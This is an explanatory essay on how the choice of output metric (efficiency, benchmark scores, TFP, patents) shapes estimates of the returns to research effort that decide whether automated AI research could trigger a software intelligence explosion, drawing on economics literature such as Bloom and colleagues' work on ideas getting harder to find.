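# How the choice of research output metric drives estimates of returns to AI software progress

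## Software progress, research effort and the threshold for acceleration

AI systems improve when developers train larger models on more computing hardware ("compute") and when researchers find ways to get more out of the hardware they already have. Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods while the amount of hardware stays fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This comparison comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

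Forecasters treat the two sources separately because AI can feed back into software much faster than into hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better chip takes years to design and manufacture, while a lab can use a better model to develop the next one almost at once. This feedback has already begun. According to figures the paper cites from the AI developer Anthropic, AI handled 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. For METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced models, the practical question is whether the rapid growth in capabilities of the past five years will speed up.

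Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from software alone, with compute and human researchers held fixed. This is stricter than many uses of "recursive self-improvement". METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) found that some writers apply that phrase to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential. Feedback alone is not enough for an explosion, because AI could do all the research and greatly speed it up at first, but new ideas could still become so hard to find that each advance takes longer than the last.

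### The Jones law of motion

The standard tool for telling these cases apart comes from economics. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation linking research effort to growth in productivity, and forecasters have since applied it to AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

A is the output metric, which represents what research has produced so far. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the money a lab spends on them. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, its proportional increase per unit of time.

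The constant θ converts effort into progress. A larger θ makes everything happen sooner but doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down. The exponent β determines how fast progress gets harder as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. Economists call this the "fishing-out" effect, because people catch the easy fish first (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The exponent λ determines how much faster progress goes when more effort is applied at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

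The ratio of the exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. This is easiest to see when λ is 1. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β and integrating over time shows that A^β is proportional to cumulative research input, if the starting level is small enough to ignore. A is then proportional to cumulative input to the power 1/β, which equals r, so A doubles r times when cumulative input doubles.

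There is also a shortcut. Suppose A and I both grow exponentially at steady rates. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the right-hand side of the law must be constant too, and any drag from the rising A has to cancel exactly against the push from the rising I. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

and so r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. This growth-ratio method needs two numbers and no statistics, which explains its popularity. It is exact only on the steady path. Erdil and his co-authors recommend it for rough estimates and warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

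Papers in this literature usually report growth rates in log points, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. One doubling a year is 0.69 log points, and a tripling is 1.1. Log points and percentages nearly coincide for an economy growing at 2% a year, but they diverge at the faster growth rates seen in software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides a 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% growth in the computing workforce and gets an r of about 4. In log points, those rates are 0.25 and 0.068, and r is closer to 3.6.

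An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% rise in another. The exponent λ is an elasticity because 1% more research input raises the growth rate of A by λ per cent. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the elasticity of research effort with respect to experimental compute at about 0.67, so 1% more experimental compute would count as about 0.67% more research effort.

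### When AI does the research

As long as people do the research, research input (I) grows about as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does the research, I depends on the efficiency of AI systems (A). The simplest model, in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, multiplies A by a fixed stock of compute, so I = kA, with k constant. If new software halves the compute that one automated researcher needs, the same data centre can run twice as many automated researchers.

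The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and co-authors estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a day of a human researcher's work. That would equal the work of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

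Putting kA in place of I turns the law into

(dA/dt)/A = θ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Now only A varies on the right-hand side, and its exponent is λ − β. If λ is greater than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ equals β (r = 1), A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is less than β (r < 1), the growth rate falls as A rises, but A keeps rising.

The threshold is 1 because each doubling of A doubles the workforce. Progress therefore speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last one, and slows down if it takes more. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies of the AI need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they finish in six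 weeks.

The table applies the law to three values of r, with λ set to 1 so that β is 1/r. The first doubling takes one month, which is the starting point Forethought uses for when AI takes over all AI research.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 17 days |
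| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| Sixth | 134 days | 30 days | 11 days |

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Even so, A grows 32-fold in the first 300 days. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly gain in frontier AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined. So an r below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows rapid growth in the first year.

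With r at 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 170 days, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that such a curve might describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over. One possible limit is the "generation time", the time it takes to complete each cycle of improvement. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, so an 11-day doubling would require much shorter runs or ways of improving a model without retraining it. Ord shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

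The value of r determines which side of the threshold a process is on, but the pace also depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which again make r about 1.4, but each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last instead of 82%. (A λ above 1 is odd, since it means that larger teams get more done per head, the opposite of stepping on toes.) Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but differs from it elsewhere. The 0.7 column of the table would be 0.57 on Ord's scale.

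All of this assumes that cognitive labour is the only input to research. AI research also needs experiments, which use compute, and the definition of a software intelligence explosion holds compute fixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for an explosion depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, the threshold stays at r = 1. In an intermediate case, where each input has a fixed elasticity, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. With the compute elasticity of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill use, labour's share is a third, so r would have to exceed 3. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the extra automated researchers mostly wait for results, and an explosion would need ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find,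 a constant team of humans could set off an explosion unaided. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, so a measured r of, say, 1.5 is not enough to tell whether an explosion would occur.

### What A stands for

The mathematics treats A as a known number, but in practice A is latent, so researchers have to infer it from other data through a model. Economists have the same problem with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China after 1978. One set of estimates puts productivity growth at 3.6% a year, while another, based on different national income figures, puts it at roughly zero. Dividing either estimate by the growth of research effort would give a plausible-looking r.

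Software is harder still, because it gets better in several ways at once. A new method may save a great deal of compute in a large model and little in a small one. It may also let a model do something that no earlier model could do at any price, and then there is no earlier cost to compare. Chan and colleagues describe it as unclear how A should weigh efficiency against new capabilities. Researchers therefore pick a stand-in, and they have several to choose from:

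- Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance.
- Inference efficiency is the inverse of the compute it takes to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and analysts often infer it from falling prices.
- Sample efficiency is the inverse of the amount of data or practice a system needs to reach a given score.
- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right.
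- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability.
- A count of research papers treats each publication as one unit of progress, although most studies use papers to measure input instead.

Only inference efficiency fits the equation I = kA without further argument, since halving the cost of running a model allows twice as many copies. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimates for computer vision, which use training efficiency, and for reinforcement learning, which use sample efficiency, are not an exact match for the model, so crossing r = 1 on those measures need not mean that progress would accelerate. For an index such as the ECI, which measures progress in points, the threshold must be in different units.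 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that Anthropic would reach self-sustaining acceleration if a one-point gain, the gap between its models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raised research productivity by 15%.

Published central estimates of r appear side by side as if they measured the same quantity. They range from about 0.8 for a chess engine to about 4 for algorithms in general. In the model behind the table, each doubling of AI software takes about 19% longer than the one before if r is 0.8, and about 40% less time if r is 4.

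## How economists measured whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have estimated β for many technologies besides AI. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which covers computer chips, crops, medicine, firms and the whole US economy. Epoch AI compares software with the paper's result for the US economy.

The study centers on research productivity, the growth rate of the output metric divided by research input. If it is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate indefinitely, an assumption in many models of economic growth. If research productivity falls, maintaining that rate takes more and more researchers.

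Data on research usually come in dollars, so Bloom and his co-authors divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. They call the result the effective number of researchers, meaning the number the budget could hire if it were spent only on wages. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Without this correction, research productivity would seem to fall in any economy where wages rise. Dividing by the wage also adjusts for talent to some extent, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

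Measuring research output requires deciding what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They admit that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

To estimate β, they set λ to 1. Research productivity in the Jones law is then θ·A^(−β), which falls by about β% when A rises by 1%. So β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A, and r is 1/β. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35% a year, so β is about 0.2 and r is about 5.

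The study's method gives the same β as the growth-ratio method when A grows at a constant rate, but a different one when growth slows. In the US economy, research input grew by 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell faster, by 5.1% a year, because economic growth was also slowing. With output growing at about 1.5% a year, the study's method gives a β of 3.4, and the growth-ratio method gives 2.9.

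### Results for chips, crops, medicine and the US economy

The table shows results from the study's 2017 working paper. The ranges for crops and medicine come from two different measures of research input. The last column is 1/β, which has no upper limit for cotton because cotton's range of β passes through zero.

| Case | Output metric | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
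| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 12- to 52-fold | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 6- to 19-fold | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 4- to 12-fold | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.7-fold rise to 4-fold fall | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 or more |
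| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Approvals per year | 5-fold | – | – |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 1.2- to 5-fold | – | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5- to 25-fold | – | – |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Listed firms, three decades | Sales | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, three decades | Stock market value | 6-fold | 0.9 | 1.1 |
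| Listed firms, three decades | Employment | 18-fold | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for over four decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, which means research productivity fell 18-fold. That estimate covers more than two dozen chip firms and equipment makers. If Bloom and colleagues count only research spending linked to semiconductor patents, the fall is 8-fold, and if they count Intel alone, it is 347-fold. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its budget had far more room to grow than the industry's.

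Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year on average and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds grew much faster, rising 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009. Pesticide and herbicide research, which also protects yields, grew more slowly. Including it cuts the β for corn from 7.2 to 4.5. For cotton, β falls from 2.5 to −0.9, and a negative value would mean that cotton yields became easier to improve.

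Medicine needed a different output metric because US life expectancy has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade, rather than exponentially. Bloom and colleagues count the years of life saved by falling death rates, and they measure research input by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on each disease. They don't report a β for medicine because its value would depend on the units.

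In the cancer results, research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. Most of their cases are mature technologies, so their results may be weak evidence about the early years of a new one.

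For the whole economy, the output metric is total factor productivity (TFP). The research input is investment in "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, music, books and films. This input rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by almost half. At that rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

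### Why β varies so much

The estimates of β range from −0.9 to 7.2. Some of this variation must be real, because chips improved by a factor of millions while crop yields doubled, and no reasonable choice of metric would make those improvements similar. Bloom and colleagues use this difference to explain why research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have one of the lowest values of β. They argue that demand for better chips drew in researchers unusually fast, so the industry went through many doublings of density, each of which made the next slightly harder.

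The size of the gap is harder to interpret because transistors per chip and bushels per acre have no common scale. β has the growth rate of A in its denominator, so a metric that grows half as fast gives twice the β for the same research and the same decline in research productivity. Clancy also cites the objection that much chip research now goes into energy efficiency, which transistor counts leave out. Chip researchers may therefore have been more productive than the 18-fold fall suggests.

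The firm data provide a cleaner test because the research input is the same kind of spending throughout and only the output metric changes. Stock market value gives a β of 0.9 and employment gives 1.8. With λ at 1, the corresponding values of r are 1.1 and 0.6, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acceleration. The samples differ, since the study keeps only firms whose output grew on the chosen metric. Even so, economists could defend either metric as a sign of a firm's success at innovation, and the Jones law gives no reason to prefer one.

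Some critics object to measuring progress in percentage terms. According to a comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, chips became about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so it should surprise no one that adding another 32 million times the original density takes more people than the first doubling did. Clancy gives a simplified example from farming. US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. The percentage growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%, so ideas became harder to find by Bloom's definition, but not if progress is measured in bushels per acre.

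The Jones law can express both positions. Bloom's baseline corresponds to β = 0. If λ and β are both 1, multiplying the equation through by A gives dA/dt = θ·I, so a constant team adds a constant amount each year, which is the critics' baseline. The choice of baseline changes the verdict only when β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips. The β estimates for corn, soybeans, wheat and the US economy are above 1, so ideas became harder to find by either standard. The critics' baseline is more useful for AI because β = 1 is also the threshold below which automated research accelerates instead of slowing down.

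Clancy's corn example also implies a β of about 1, against 4.5 to 7.2 in the study. Both use the same output metric, but the estimates differ because Clancy's example counts all agricultural research, which was flat, while the study counts research aimed at corn, which was rising fast.

The difficulty of matching research to results limited which cases Bloom and colleagues could include. They looked at many more technologies than they reported, according to a passage from their paper that Erdil and colleagues quote. One was light, for which the economist William Nordhaus had built a long price series. But better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and the team "simply did not know how to construct a research series" covering them all. The remaining cases are those in which one identifiable group of researchers worked on one measurable thing. A technology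 that improves by borrowing from many fields, as light did, is likely to be left out, and nobody knows whether its β would be higher or lower.

Bloom and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that a different output metric would overturn their main finding. As Bui (2025) summarises it in slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, research input doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of their cases, so constant research productivity would require the true growth rate of output to double just as often. Nobody has observed such growth, and a measurement error of the same size every year would not hide it. When the published study measures semiconductor output by TFP instead of transistor counts, research productivity still falls by a factor of 5 to 13.

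That argument supports the direction of the result but not the estimated size of β. If official figures had understated US TFP growth by one percentage point every year, so that it was 2.5% rather than 1.5%, research productivity would still have fallen steeply, though the growth-ratio method would give an r of 0.58 instead of 0.35. A constant error like this cannot change Bloom's answer to whether β is above zero. But an AI forecaster needs to know whether β is above or below 1, and the error could change that answer when the estimate is close to 1.

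### What the US productivity data can show

The US economy has the longest series in the study, and its result is the one AI forecasters are most likely to quote. Epoch AI puts the published estimate of r at about 0.32, slightly above the 0.29 implied by the working paper. Epoch AI's own replication gives a median of about 0.25.

Both numbers are far below 1, but the data behind them are weak. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research input and TFP. When two series rise together that closely, it is very hard to separate the effect of more research (λ) from the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β). A large λ with a large β fits about as well as a small λ with a small β, so decades of annual figures amount to an effective sample of about 3 data points. The Jones law has three unknown constants, and fitting them along with even the simplest noise term takes at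 least four data points.

Erdil and colleagues also tested whether including research input fits the data better than a model in which research has no effect on TFP (λ = 0). The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if that model were true, chance would produce an apparent effect at least this strong about 13% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the data provide no significant evidence that research input affects TFP.

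With so little independent information, the test could easily miss a real effect, so few economists would conclude that research does nothing. But the result does undermine treating 0.25 or 0.32 as a measured fact about how research turns into growth. If λ were zero, the 41-fold fall in research productivity would only reflect dividing a fairly flat series by a rising one. Erdil and colleagues say this problem is common, and that in practice often no measure of research input does better than assuming that research has no effect.

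The models that Bloom and colleagues tested still fail under the reanalysis. If research productivity were constant, a 23-fold rise in research should have raised the growth rate 23-fold, but the growth rate didn't rise at all. This comparison doesn't require estimating λ or β. The results for chips and crops also use separate data.

### Total factor productivity as a measure of innovation

Other critics think that TFP is the wrong thing to measure. Guzey and Rischel (2021) wrote an essay on the study, with a title ending in the claim that TFP "should never be used as a measure of innovation". According to Clancy, they argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology and much less from improving old ones. For example, if faster horses became harder to breed every year, a study of horse-breeding would find falling research productivity but miss the progress in transport that came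 from the invention of the car.

TFP covers the whole economy, so it should in principle capture new technologies, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to invention. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less. Both changes lower measured output, and so raise the estimate of β, without making ideas harder to find. The estimate also depends on how economists construct TFP. Erdil and colleagues point to a 2022 model by Jones that treats gains from better resource allocation separately, which leaves less growth to attribute to ideas and so lowers r.

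Bloom and colleagues had already considered the point about new technologies in their working paper, using the extreme case in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from inventing new ones. Even then, a constant number of researchers should sustain constant growth in the whole economy, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity contradicts that. This reply is fair, but it can only persuade someone who accepts TFP. The medical and company data provide a better reply because they include the effects of new technologies. Medicine has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, and a firm can raise its sales with any technology, yet research productivity fell in both datasets. Sales have some of the same faults as TFP, though, since a firm can grow by entering a bigger market without inventing anything.

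In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that the study they criticize divides each period's growth by the number of researchers working in that same period. Agricultural research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years and gradually loses its value. After examining farm data, they doubt that a decline in researchers' productivity caused the slowdown in productivity growth. Ignoring a fixed delay between research and its results would not create a false decline in research productivity if research had always grown at the same rate, because research from ten years ago would show the same trend as today's. It can mislead when research effort suddenly grows faster, since researchers are counted long before their results appear.

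### Whether the slowdown comes after discovery

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (Asterisk, 2025) accepts that productivity growth has slowed but argues that the cause lies outside research. It starts from the study's crop data. If seed companies kept producing better varieties but farmers did not buy them, because they had not heard of them or thought them too risky, yields would stagnate and the method would count this as a fall in research productivity.

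In a 2025 working paper, Teresa Fort and colleagues linked US census records on firms to patents. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977. The data vary too much to be sure of the increase, but they show nothing like the decline that Bloom's results would predict. To check that firms were not just patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

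The stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk takes this to mean that firms are inventing as well as ever but earning less from their inventions. It cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within the average US firm has kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms have gained market share. The causes are uncertain but could include the market power of established firms, regulation or weaker financing for promising newcomers.

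These findings conflict with Bloom's less than the titles suggest, because the two groups count different things. Bloom counts fixed percentage improvements, and a patent need not deliver one. Firms could produce patents at a constant rate per dollar while each new patent raises output by a smaller percentage. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can change patent counts without any change in research. Clancy reviews several other direct measures of science, and most of them suggest a slowdown. For example, before the 1970s nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in science went to work from the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50%.

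Under the Jones law, the choice of metric determines whether r for American research over recent decades is below, at or above the threshold of 1. If A is the total number of patents so far, and each unit of research produces a constant number of them, then β and r are both 1. If A counted only breakthrough patents, r would be above 1, because each one now takes less research to produce. With TFP, r is about 0.3.

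If Fort and colleagues are right that the problem is getting inventions to market, much of what lowers r in the US economy would not slow an AI lab that uses its own models for research.

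## Why the units of output change the estimated returns

Part of the gap between r for productivity and r for patents is real, because a patent and a percentage gain in productivity are different achievements. But r would also change if economists expressed the same data on another scale.

Suppose that one team measures AI software by its efficiency, A, and a second team uses B = A^k, where k can be any positive number. (This k has nothing to do with the constant in I = kA.) If k is 1/2, B is the square root of efficiency. In percentage terms B grows k times as fast as A, so the second team can rewrite the Jones law as

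(dB/dt)/B = kθ·B^(−β/k)·I^λ

This is still a Jones law with the same λ, but β/k replaces β, so the returns to research effort are k·r instead of r. By choosing k, the second team can report any positive value for the returns. No data could prove that value wrong, because the two equations predict the same efficiency at every date.

Changing only the unit doesn't change the estimated returns. If B is 100 times A, both grow at the same percentage rate, and only θ changes. Researchers can therefore set efficiency to 1 in 2012 or to 100 in 2024 and get the same estimate. But the estimate does depend on how much better a system has to be before they count it as twice as good.

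### Linking output to research input

The threshold at r = 1 came from assuming that research input is proportional to A once AI does the research. Ho and Whitfill start from a more general assumption, that input is proportional to A^c. The exponent c is the percentage rise in effective research input caused by a 1% rise in the output metric. Putting A^c in place of I, and letting θ absorb the constant of proportionality, gives

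(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(cλ−β)

Progress accelerates if cλ > β, or equivalently c·r > 1. Ho and Whitfill give the condition as λ/β > 1, which is correct only if c = 1.

The product c·r is the same for both teams. Since A^c equals B^(c/k), the second team's exponent is c/k, and multiplying that by k·r gives c·r. If a metric shows slower past progress, each 1% of progress on that metric contributes more to research.

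Suppose a lab's software doubles in efficiency every year for eight years, while its research effort doubles every two years. Efficiency doubles eight times and effort four times, so the growth-ratio method gives r = 2. Suppose also that A is inference efficiency and c is 1. The table shows those eight years on five scales. The last two are scores that rise by one point each time efficiency doubles.

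| Output metric | Start | End | r | c | c·r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, A | 1 | 256 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Square of A | 1 | 65,536 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Square root of A | 1 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + log2(A) | 1 | 9 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 + log2(A) | 100 | 108 | 0.03 | 72 | 2 |

For the two scores, c changes as the score rises, so the value given is an average over the eight years. On the score that starts at 1, c increases from 0.7 to 6.2.

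The values of r run from 4 to almost zero, but c·r is 2 in every row. Here, r is the number of doublings of the metric per doubling of past effort, and c is the number of doublings of AI research input per doubling of the metric. Multiplying them cancels the metric and leaves the number of doublings of AI research input per doubling of past effort. That number is 2 because four doublings of effort produced enough software progress to double an automated workforce eight times.

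Tadepalli makes this point formally. The level of technology has no natural units, so historical data cannot identify β or c separately, only the combination cλ/β. If growth is steady, a forecaster can estimate that combination by dividing the growth rate of the research work that a fixed stock of compute can do by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar logic to longer feedback loops, in which better algorithms make a model more capable and the more capable model then improves algorithms. The strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a new capability scale rises by twice the percentage for the same algorithmic gain, each 1% rise on that scale contributes half as much to research, so the product stays the same.

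### Scores with an arbitrary zero

The two scores in the table both gain eight points in eight years and differ only in where they start, yet r is 0.79 for one and 0.03 for the other. The r values differ because the scores are on an interval scale, where both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Celsius is also an interval scale. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is a 100% increase in Celsius but a 36% increase in Fahrenheit, so the percentage has no physical meaning. On a ratio scale, such as length or the compute needed to train a model, zero means none of the quantity and only the unit is arbitrary, so percentage growth is the same in any unit.

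Chess ratings and capability indices such as the ECI have arbitrary zeros. The Jones law is about growth rates, so putting such a score directly into it gives an r that depends on where the zero was set.

A forecaster can still use the score by working in points. In the example, each point took 41% more research effort, or half a doubling. Once AI does the research, the lab gains points at an accelerating rate if each new point raises research input by more than 41%. In the example, each point doubles research input, so the lab's gains accelerate. This result doesn't depend on the starting score. The 15% threshold that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates for the ECI is also per point.

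Even whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of a metric that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which is faster than exponential growth. But the logarithm of the same metric rises roughly with the square of time, so its percentage growth falls every month, which is slower than exponential growth.

Ord shows that if one output metric has a vertical asymptote at a certain date, so does any other metric that must grow without limit whenever the first one does. This doesn't hold for a score with a maximum. For example, a system's mean time between failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%, so progress on the same system has an asymptote by one measure and only a perfect score by the other.

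### Choosing between X, log X and exp(X)

Erdil and colleagues consider the Jones law appropriate when exponential growth in research input should eventually lead to exponential growth in the output metric, A. Researchers with a series X can use this rule to decide whether to use X, log X or exp(X) as A.

The rule excludes both scores in the example, because they rose in a straight line while research effort grew exponentially. The researcher should use the exponential of the score instead. This also solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, because adding 99 points to a score only multiplies its exponential by a constant.

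But the rule doesn't determine whether to use efficiency, its square or its square root, because any power of an exponential is also an exponential, and raising the metric to the power k multiplies r by k. Taking the exponential of a score has the same problem, because the researcher has to pick a base. In the example, r is 2 with base 2, 2.9 with base e and 6.6 with base 10, and all three metrics pass the test. The exponential of life expectancy would also pass, but r would be ten times as large with life expectancy in years as in decades.

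The rule is also hard to check for AI, because checking it requires knowing how output grew over time. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they assumed a constant rate, on evidence they consider quite weak. They suspect that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. If so, output may not have had the steady exponential growth that makes a metric suitable.

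### What c is for each metric

For inference efficiency, c is 1 if twice as many copies provide twice the research input. A paper co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought assumes that they do. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about the paper, objects that two identical AI systems are unlike two new employees, who bring different training and ideas.

The post's author replies with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a lab can copy at will. Her copies start with the same ideas but can retrain and develop new ones, whereas a lab that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able engineers. The commenter grants that the contributions of a few Avas might add up but expects diminishing returns after that, since a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

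Both could be right, at different scales. The Jones law already allows for some duplicated work through λ, but estimates of λ come from teams of different people. If identical copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, c is below 1. In the eight-year example, where r is 2, c could fall to 0.5 before progress stopped accelerating. Doubling the number of copies would then add only 41% to research input. If r were 1.1, each doubling would have to add at least 88% to keep progress accelerating.

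Training efficiency has no fixed relationship to the effective number of AI researchers. A lab that needs half as much compute to train a given model can use the freed compute to train a better one. The value of c then depends on how much better the new model is at research and how much compute it takes to run. As Ho and Whitfill point out, c is 1 only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

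Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in effect estimate c at about 2. They start from Epoch AI's r of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision and ask how many extra copies would be as useful as a doubling of training efficiency. After such a doubling, the lab can train a model with twice the effective compute (actual compute multiplied by training efficiency), and that model does more with each unit of compute it runs on. The lab can also run the model with about 30% less compute, which is worth half a doubling of copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate the combined benefit at about 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They settle on 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

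They then adjust for other factors, such as fixed hardware and approaching limits on software, which lower their median r to 1.2. These adjustments are roughly proportional, so if c had been 1 instead of 2, the median would have been about 0.6. Their median forecast therefore accelerates only because of how they convert training efficiency into copies.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates c at 1 to 1.1 in an online *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and AI labour. Greenblatt guesses that doubling what a lab gets out of its training compute is about as hard as cutting a model's running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Lower running costs allow more copies, but Greenblatt discounts work done in parallel by raising it to the power 0.7. Cheaper models are also smaller and therefore faster, which raises the exponent on cost to 0.8. Multiplying 1.25 by 0.8 gives a c of 1,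 and small gains from other improvements could raise it to 1.1. Greenblatt is "pretty confused" about the 1.25 and considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. By the same calculation, c could range from 0.4 to 1.6.

The discount for parallel work overlaps with λ. An r estimated from the growth of research teams already reflects that discount, so multiplying it by Greenblatt's c would apply the discount twice. Expressed as an equivalent number of extra researchers, the central estimate is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, closer to the 2 that Davidson and Houlden use.

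Compute bottlenecks make the uncertainty about c more important. Ho and Whitfill's compute elasticity implies that r must exceed 3 if c is 1, but only 1.5 if c is 2.

### Intelligence as the output

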